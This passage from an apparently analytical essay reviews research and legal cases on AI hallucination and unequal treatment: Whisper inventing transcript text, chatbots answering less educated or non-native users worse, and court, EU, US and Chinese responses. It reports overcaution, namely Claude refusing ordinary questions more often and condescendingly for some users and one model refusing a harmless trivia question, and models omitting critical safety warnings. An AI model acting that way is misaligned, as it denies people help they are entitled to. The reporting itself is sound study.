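The standard measure of such software is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a service transcribes 100 sentences of 15 words each and adds 15 invented words to one of them. Its error rate rises by one percentage point, just as if it had misheard one word in each of 15 sentences. But a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", while an invented sentence about a knife gives the reader no such clue.

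An average hallucination rate hides differences between groups of speakers. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on 6,185 longer recordings and confirmed 56 hallucinations, all by Whisper. Of these, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia. Whisper's hallucination rate was 0.9% overall, but 1.2% for people with aphasia and 0.2% for everyone else.

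Error rates also varied among people with aphasia. Across the six services, the word error rate was about 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six for people with the mildest type and last for those with the most severe, so a buyer who looked only at the overall ranking could choose the wrong service for the patients who most need one.

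Mei and colleagues also asked people with aphasia what a correct transcript would look like. All six who answered wanted the stutters and false starts removed, leaving "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Six people is a tiny sample, and a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might want every stumble kept. The choice matters because Whisper did better than Amazon's service when the reference transcript kept most of the stumbles, and worse when it left them out. People with aphasia, whose speech was being transcribed, had some say in what counted as correct, and the researchers could still measure the software against it.

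Critics can fairly claim this work as a success for their approach, since the researchers began by asking whom the errors harm. But answering that question took ordinary measurement, using repeated runs, human transcripts and counts. Without it, critics would have had a few strange sentences and no way to tell whether the errors affected some people more than others. Part of the remedy was also technical. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of them, though 9 of those were from people with aphasia.

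The researchers treated hallucination as something to count, but they also asked whether hiring software that relies on such transcripts might break American disability law, and they called on OpenAI to involve people with aphasia in designing its systems. This is another counterexample to the strong foreclosure claim, though one team's work doesn't show how common such questions are. The team was also unusual in including a journalist, Hilke Schellmann. She and Garance Burke reported for the Associated Press that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor's visits.

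### Newer speech systems

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues considered these hallucinations a problem specific to OpenAI, because rival services invented nothing when given the same 187 recordings. The test favoured the rivals, since the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that speech models from several other makers wrote text for a quarter or more of a set of noise recordings that should have produced none. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which one large version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The two tests used different clips, so their figures do not show which system is worse.

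The evidence on accents is more encouraging. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on about 43,000 recordings to see whether newer systems, which contain a full language model, would favour speakers of standard English. The same large version of Whisper added 9.62 words for every 100 spoken in an Indian accent, but fewer than one per 100 in an American accent. Most of the additions for Indian speakers were repeated phrases or small grammatical words. About 9% were inventions that changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". All five newer systems added fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the same recordings.

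Black Americans still had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. The model that was most accurate for them also had the widest relative gap between Black and white speakers, getting 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong but only 2.8% of white speakers' words. Whether newer systems count as fairer therefore depends on whether one compares each group with its own past or with other groups. There is less evidence on aphasia, because Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023.

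### The same question from different people

A chatbot can also treat people unequally because of what they tell it about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science or common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 model. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, varying the person's education, level of English and country, and compared the answers with the models' answers without one.

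On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, smaller for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4. The user's country mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians, while GPT-4 and Llama hardly varied by country.

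Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one that the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. Kalai and colleagues want models to abstain when they are unsure, but Claude could answer these questions when somebody else asked them, so in effect it set a higher threshold for answering people with less schooling. Researchers who counted only false answers would mistake those refusals for caution.

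The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and no real users took part. The paper cites research in which native speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent and less trustworthy, so people might also do badly with a human helper. The study compared the chatbots with themselves, not with human helpers, so it cannot show which are fairer.

Later tests suggest that this kind of gap has narrowed but not closed. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, described the user to three Claude models as having a basic or an advanced reading level. On medical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet got 31% right for basic readers and 41% for advanced ones, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 51% and 52%. But on a set of hard science questions the later model still had a gap of five points. Some of the basic readers were plainly children, so the comparison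 is not purely about education. The models also overreacted to details that had nothing to do with the question. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, one declined to help with illegal activities. (The answer is Greece.)

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as customer-service agents for simulated customers. The agents made a wrong decision in 8.3% of conversations with a neutral customer and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the other characters. Some characters made agents less likely to finish the task. This is only indirect evidence about factual answers, but it does not suggest that current models make many more mistakes for some kinds of customer than for others.

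The remaining differences may lie more in what models leave out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five recent models 100 everyday decisions, each with facts the user needed to know. Someone with an attached garage who asks where to keep a generator dry, for example, needs a warning about carbon monoxide. The assistant's stored notes either described the user as anxious, easily overwhelmed by details about health or money and "not good with numbers", or held three irrelevant facts. With the notes describing an anxious user, the share of answers that omitted something critical rose from 6% to 18% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 28% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 5% to 12% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The increases for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

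Many of these answers would pass a fact-check, as would the two summaries of the nurses' strike. Nobody had asked the models to leave out the warning, though a defender could say they were being considerate, since someone who finds details overwhelming may well want fewer of them. Cahyono did not test whether real readers made worse decisions, and other AI models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers.

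The way people write also matters. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models real requests for writing help, reworded to make the English more or less fluent. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror weak vocabulary and organisation, so the people who needed the most help got worse prose back. The study measured the quality of the writing, not whether the answers were true.

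### Other languages

Studies disagree on whether models hallucinate more in languages with less training text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) tested six families of open models in 30 languages. The models produced more hallucinated text in widely used languages because they wrote longer answers in them. After adjusting for length, the rate had no apparent connection with how much material in a language exists online. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found higher rates in the languages with less material. Rates were especially high in Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better.

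One of the two studies measures the share of text that is hallucinated, and the other measures the share of answers that contain any hallucination. Both rely on trained detectors, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that automatic measures of factual accuracy work poorly outside English. It also describes a comparison in which Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates, probably because the models so often replied "I don't know". A company could truthfully advertise those rates in Nairobi or Lagos even though its customers there would get less from the product than customers in London.

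### What users notice

Companies commonly tell users to check a chatbot's answers, but some people are better able to do this than others. In an experiment on searching for information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trusting the chatbot helped people when its answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot had misled them. If less educated users also receive more wrong answers, they are disadvantaged twice, though none of these experiments tested both effects on the same people.

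Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, tried to measure how reliable chatbots seem to their users. In autumn 2025, 193 adults with no professional experience of AI each tried two of five well-known chatbots. They asked questions whose answers they could check themselves, and trick questions, such as one about the career of a chemist who never existed. They then rated five pairs of statements, each with one favourable statement, such as "The response was factually reliable", and one unfavourable statement. Each pair's score runs from −1 to +1.

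On average, participants gave the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources they could verify and only 0.09 for presenting information without misleading confidence. So they complained more about how hard errors were to detect than about how often the chatbots were wrong. The prompts were meant to provoke errors, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers also did not check which answers were false. They point out that users cannot report errors they do not detect, so a chatbot that misled everyone would score well. In a survey by Mei and colleagues, five of the seven respondents with aphasia said that speech-to-text worked "moderately well" for them, perhaps because they too had not detected some errors. All seven were concerned when the researchers showed them text that Whisper had invented.

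The scale barely measures responsibility. Its statements concern the response, the model and the user's success in steering it, and none mentions the company. Hou and colleagues did ask people to divide responsibility for a restaurant chatbot's mistake, but they varied what those people had read about AI beforehand. An experiment closer to *Mata v. Avianca* would keep the false answer the same and vary whether the company had warned the user and whether the user was a professional with a duty to check.

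Müller and colleagues observe that incoherent and unverifiable claims are common in human misinformation too. One difference is that a false newspaper story looks the same to every reader, so a rival paper or an angry subject can correct it, while a chatbot's false answer may reach only the person who asked. That person cannot know that someone with a different biography got a better answer. Researchers discovered this disparity by testing chatbots with invented users.

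### Whether catastrophe crowds out the present

Luccioni and LaCroix, who think warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies, also argue that such warnings draw attention away from harms like these. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different portrayals of AI, some presenting it as a threat to human existence.

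Those portrayals made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which remained the greater concern. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a sizeable distraction effect, so the results are good evidence that frightening stories about catastrophe don't make people worry less about other harms.

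However, someone can become more afraid of a rogue superintelligence and stay just as angry about a chatbot that invents court cases. But a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another, and a legislative committee has limited time. Freire and colleagues similarly list funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the setting of institutional agendas as questions the experiments leave open. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

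The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts institutions, rather than the public, still have to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of one common version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn distract from present harms. For the first step, it offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the resulting race then made people worry about extinction. It also argues that hype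 need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

The same caution applies to counts of research. Safety papers overtook ethics papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, but this indicates distraction only if there would otherwise have been more work on ethics. Researchers might get better evidence by finding a funder that changed its priorities after a prominent warning and comparing its later grants with those of similar funders that did not. They could make similar comparisons of committee hearings, or of the space newspapers give to each kind of harm.

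Hoes and Gilardi also tested stories about catastrophe, which are very different from an engineer's account of hallucination. If an engineer's account discourages political questions at all, it is probably because it makes the problem look dull and already under control. To test that, researchers could give one group an explanation of the Mata case in terms of tokens and training, give another an account of who sold the product and who had to check its output, and ask both what should happen next. They could then count how many people in each group mention OpenAI.

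## How courts, regulators and governments have treated hallucination and safety

Courts, regulators and legislatures exist partly to decide who is responsible for harm and who makes the rules, so their work offers another test of the foreclosure claim. If treating hallucination and safety as technical problems stopped people from asking political questions, those questions should be missing from that work.

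### Who gets caught with invented citations

The fullest record is a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that in nearly all of them, a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database does not include inventions that nobody noticed.

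Most of the people caught in the United States are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

Lawyers who submit AI-tainted filings mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* studied 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that half of the firms involved were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Such firms make up much of the profession, and Pfefferkorn did not compare the figures with each group's share of court filings, so the figures do not show that small firms are more careless. She does say that heavy caseloads and little support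 staff make checking harder for them.

People without a lawyer have even less help, but may have the most to gain from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that the World Justice Project ranked the US 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice, and that some plaintiffs and small firms have won cases with the help of AI, including a $27.5 million verdict. A court that banned chatbots would protect opponents and judges from invented cases, but would take away the only legal help some people can afford.

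The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light, but the trend is consistent with the best models having almost stopped fabricating citations. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". Yet Pfefferkorn used his database as evidence for a political argument about which lawyers get into trouble and what the companies that sell these tools owe them.

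### Whether punishing the lawyer closes the matter

In *Mata v. Avianca* and many later cases, federal judges relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it. In their orders, judges often focus on what the signer did after the error came out. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and also suggested that candour might have led to a lighter penalty.

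Lawyers can control whether they tell the truth, so it is sensible to punish them for lying. Doing so also shifts the dispute from a chatbot that produced fake precedents to one lawyer's honesty, much as a complaint about wages at Hawthorne became a report on one worker's medical bills. But the judges treat hallucination as professional misconduct rather than a fault in a model that engineers should fix, so the narrowing here comes from a legal habit and owes little to the technical framing.

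In *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool for lawyers, the appeals court warned that the risk of hallucination remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that look up documents before answering. It also mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Both the warning and the rule leave filers responsible for checking.

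That arrangement works only if the threat of punishment makes lawyers check their citations, which Rodriguez (2026) questions in a law review article on Rule 11. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. Chatbot use grew over the same years, and more people were looking for fake citations, so the figures don't measure how many lawyers the penalties deterred. But one well-publicised fine was not enough to stop the problem. Pfefferkorn wants courts and bar associations to make lawyers learn about the tools' faults, but she also thinks the companies must not oversell the tools. The individual orders mostly don't discuss whether the tools should be deployed, but the accumulated record has given scholars a reason to do so.

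### A court that held the company responsible

In January 2026, a Google search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") brought up an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above the ordinary results. It began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It also falsely linked the publisher to firms that really were shady. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, never mentioned the publisher.

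Two publishing companies sued Google over false claims in its AI Overviews, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the falsehood was ordinary, but the court's theory of liability was new. German courts had generally held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone reported an obvious violation, whereas the Munich judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement.

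PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes their reasons. The overview reworded the material and organised it under new headings. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers could not sue the owners of those websites, who had never made the claims, so treating Google as a mere intermediary would have left nobody to hold responsible.

Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google argued users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In their view, Google could have compared the overview with its sources, but it had not done so even after the publishers complained.

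The ruling places the duty to check AI answers on the company, whereas American judges placed it on lawyers. The two approaches are compatible because Schwartz had a professional duty to check ChatGPT's answers, while the publishers had not asked Google's AI anything and could not have prevented its mistake. The judges in the Google case needed no theory of machine minds to give the company's claim to free expression less weight, since they reasoned that an algorithm's output expresses nobody's conviction and that AI search is mainly a commercial service.

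The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that the ruling undermines the defence that a hallucination is "just some technical bug". Google played down the mistakes in public as "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), but its main defence in court was that it was passing on other people's content. This complicates the interest claim, because being described as a search engine would have saved Google money, while calling the overview a defective product would have helped the publishers.

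The decision is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. The publishers sought a ban on the statement that they sold subscriptions unethically, but neither overview contained it. The judges refused, because they would prohibit an implied statement only if the text made the inference unavoidable. By that standard, a hospital's nurses could hardly sue over a summary of their strike that was accurate but slanted to make them look greedy.

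Four days later, another German court, in Berlin, reached a different result. A perfume maker had sued Google over AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The court decided that Google was not using the trademarks as its own advertising, partly because it backed each statement with a link to a search result. The two cases involved different areas of law, but together they suggest that a company faces greater risk when its AI adds something its sources do not contain.

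### The narrow idea of accuracy in EU law

The Munich judges relied on German law protecting a company's reputation because they held that the European Union's AI Act only lets victims complain to regulators. Li and colleagues see a deeper problem in EU law on AI and data, which they argue inherits a narrow idea of accuracy. They describe three layers of risk and say that accuracy rules mainly address part of the first.

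1. **Epistemic instability:** An answer may be unreliable as knowledge even if it matches the facts, because the user cannot see what supports it or how uncertain it is. As models improve, people check less, so the remaining errors can do more damage.
2. **User misdirection:** A reply can steer people without containing a false statement. Li and colleagues mention a user who was talking about sushi when ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, complete with a working link. An OpenAI engineer put such cases down to hallucination.
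3. **Social-scale effects:** If millions of people get similar answers, minority views may become harder to find and people may lose practice in thinking critically. No single answer has to be wrong for this to happen.

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in education, hiring and policing. A general chatbot that summarises a tenant's lease usually falls outside that rule. The largest general-purpose models have extra duties, but the code of practice for them does not list hallucination among the systemic risks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. A bank clerk can find and correct a wrong entry, but a language model may produce a false sentence once and a different one the next time. The Digital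 Services Act makes online platforms report the error rates of their automated moderation tools, but these rates don't measure whether an accurate answer manipulates its reader.

Li and colleagues criticise EU law both for relying too much on accuracy and for failing to require it in most everyday uses. The two criticisms are consistent, because Li and colleagues consider accuracy necessary but insufficient. Their stronger claim is the "accuracy paradox", that pursuing accuracy can itself cause harm, for example by pushing companies towards safe, mainstream answers. They present this as a risk of regulation but don't show that EU rules have changed any company's answers. They also tend to assume that accuracy comes with fluency and confidence. But a model can also make fewer errors by abstaining more often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, and admitting ignorance gives users a reason to keep checking.

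Their first proposed remedy is for models to express uncertainty and abstain when appropriate, which Kalai and colleagues also want. They disagree with the engineers about pluralism, because they think models should show a range of views and sources on disputed matters. A court or regulator could enforce that only if somebody first decided which views to include.

### False statements about named people

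A complaint to Norway's data protection authority has directly tested the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed it in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports.

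The campaign group noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results. Noyb is openly fighting a powerful company, so its request for a technical fix suggests that technical and political demands can go together. The Irish regulator took over the case within months because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. The case was still pending in early 2026, according to noyb's case page.

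Other complaints have got little further. A security researcher in Poland complained about false biographical details in 2023, and noyb brought an earlier case in Austria in 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that only one European authority had issued a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. That was Italy's, which fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Its findings concerned transparency, a data breach, the lack of age checks and the use of personal data for training without a proper legal basis, so the fine was not a penalty for false statements.

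OpenAI asked the Tribunale di Roma (2026) to annul it, and the court did so in March 2026. The court's reasons, published in May, rested only on which authority had jurisdiction. PPC Land reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, so the question of OpenAI's responsibility went unanswered.

Regulators achieved more through informal pressure. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI quickly published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. A public authority can therefore change a company's product without winning a case, though these changes did not stop ChatGPT from making up a crime.

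### Governments that choose the reference truth

Benchmark designers have to choose which answers count as true, and governments have begun to make some of that choice for them. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second requires it not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

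In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office tells agencies to write both conditions into their contracts. Vendors have to supply documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give federal users a way to report answers that break the rules. The buying agency judges whether a vendor has complied. If it ends a contract because the vendor broke the conditions and didn't fix the breach, it can charge the vendor for removing the system.

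An engineer could accept most of the first condition, including the part about uncertainty. The second uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma. The order objects to concepts including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", although social scientists study both and disagree about the evidence. If a model accurately summarised research on racial discrimination in hiring, one official might find the summary truthful and another ideological. The reliance on documents makes such rulings on single answers less likely, and companies can still sell different models to other customers.

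China's rules reach much further because they cover services offered to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit false and harmful information and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. An earlier draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version asks providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, which a company can do even if its model sometimes hallucinates.

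A 2024 technical document by a Chinese standards committee turned these rules into tests. Companies must have at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Companies run the tests, while the internet regulator decides whether services that could influence public opinion have met its requirements. These rules require a model to refuse some questions however confident it is, unlike the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

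Bringing questions about truth back into politics, as critics of depoliticisation generally want, can also narrow inquiry. The public learns less if people with a stake in the results also control the tests. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A hallucination rate would not reveal these refusals, because they contain no false statements, and a tester following the official rules would count them as successes. The American order leaves researchers free to publish what they like, but a company hoping for federal contracts may hesitate to advertise its work on racial bias. Comparing what vendors published before and after July 2025 could show whether that has happened.

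### Safety becomes a political fight

By 2026, AI safety was plainly being discussed outside technical circles. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

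Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

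Safety researchers usually value a developer's ability to correct its model because it offers a way to fix dangerous behaviour. The Pentagon treated the same ability as a danger because a supplier could use it against the customer. The dispute was over who should have this power, but the judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully towards a supplier. The people whom the military might watch or attack were not parties to the case, and it could not settle whether anyone should build such systems.

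Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in Congress that address broader questions. None had become law by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

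The liability rule directly addresses Dobbe's worry that "unintended harm" shifts the blame to users. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped Avianca, because ChatGPT only wrote text and took no action against the airline. The bills might also return part of the dispute to experts. Legislators would decide in public that the government may block a dangerous model, and evaluators would decide which models are dangerous. This resembles Britain's decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates, and people could defend it in the same way, as long as a later Congress could change the rules.

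### The questions that still go unasked

The strong foreclosure claim is hard to sustain against this record. Google described its false overviews as narrow errors, but German judges still asked whose statements they were. Charlotin considers hallucination mostly technical, but his data helped a scholar ask what vendors owe their customers. Members of Congress want technical evaluations and liability in the same bill. Like Castel's opinion, these examples count against every version of the claim except one about what researchers ask one another.

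The weak claim depends on what the disputes leave out. Courts hear only the cases people bring, so they see a ruined reputation or a fake precedent more often than a slanted summary or an omitted warning. Two publishers could hire lawyers to sue Google, but someone who loses an eviction case after citing an invented precedent is more likely to appear in Charlotin's database than to sue the company that made the chatbot. Few of these proceedings address whether a company should have released the product to people who cannot check its output.

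Weak foreclosure would produce gaps like these, but the technical framing may not be their cause. In Rome the cause was jurisdiction, in the American sanctions cases it was a rule directed at whoever signs a filing, and for people without lawyers it is often a lack of money. To test whether the framing adds to these obstacles, a researcher could compare legislative hearings on the same product, some that opened with testimony from engineers and others that opened with testimony from people harmed by the product's errors. The researcher could then count how often legislators in each group asked who should pay.
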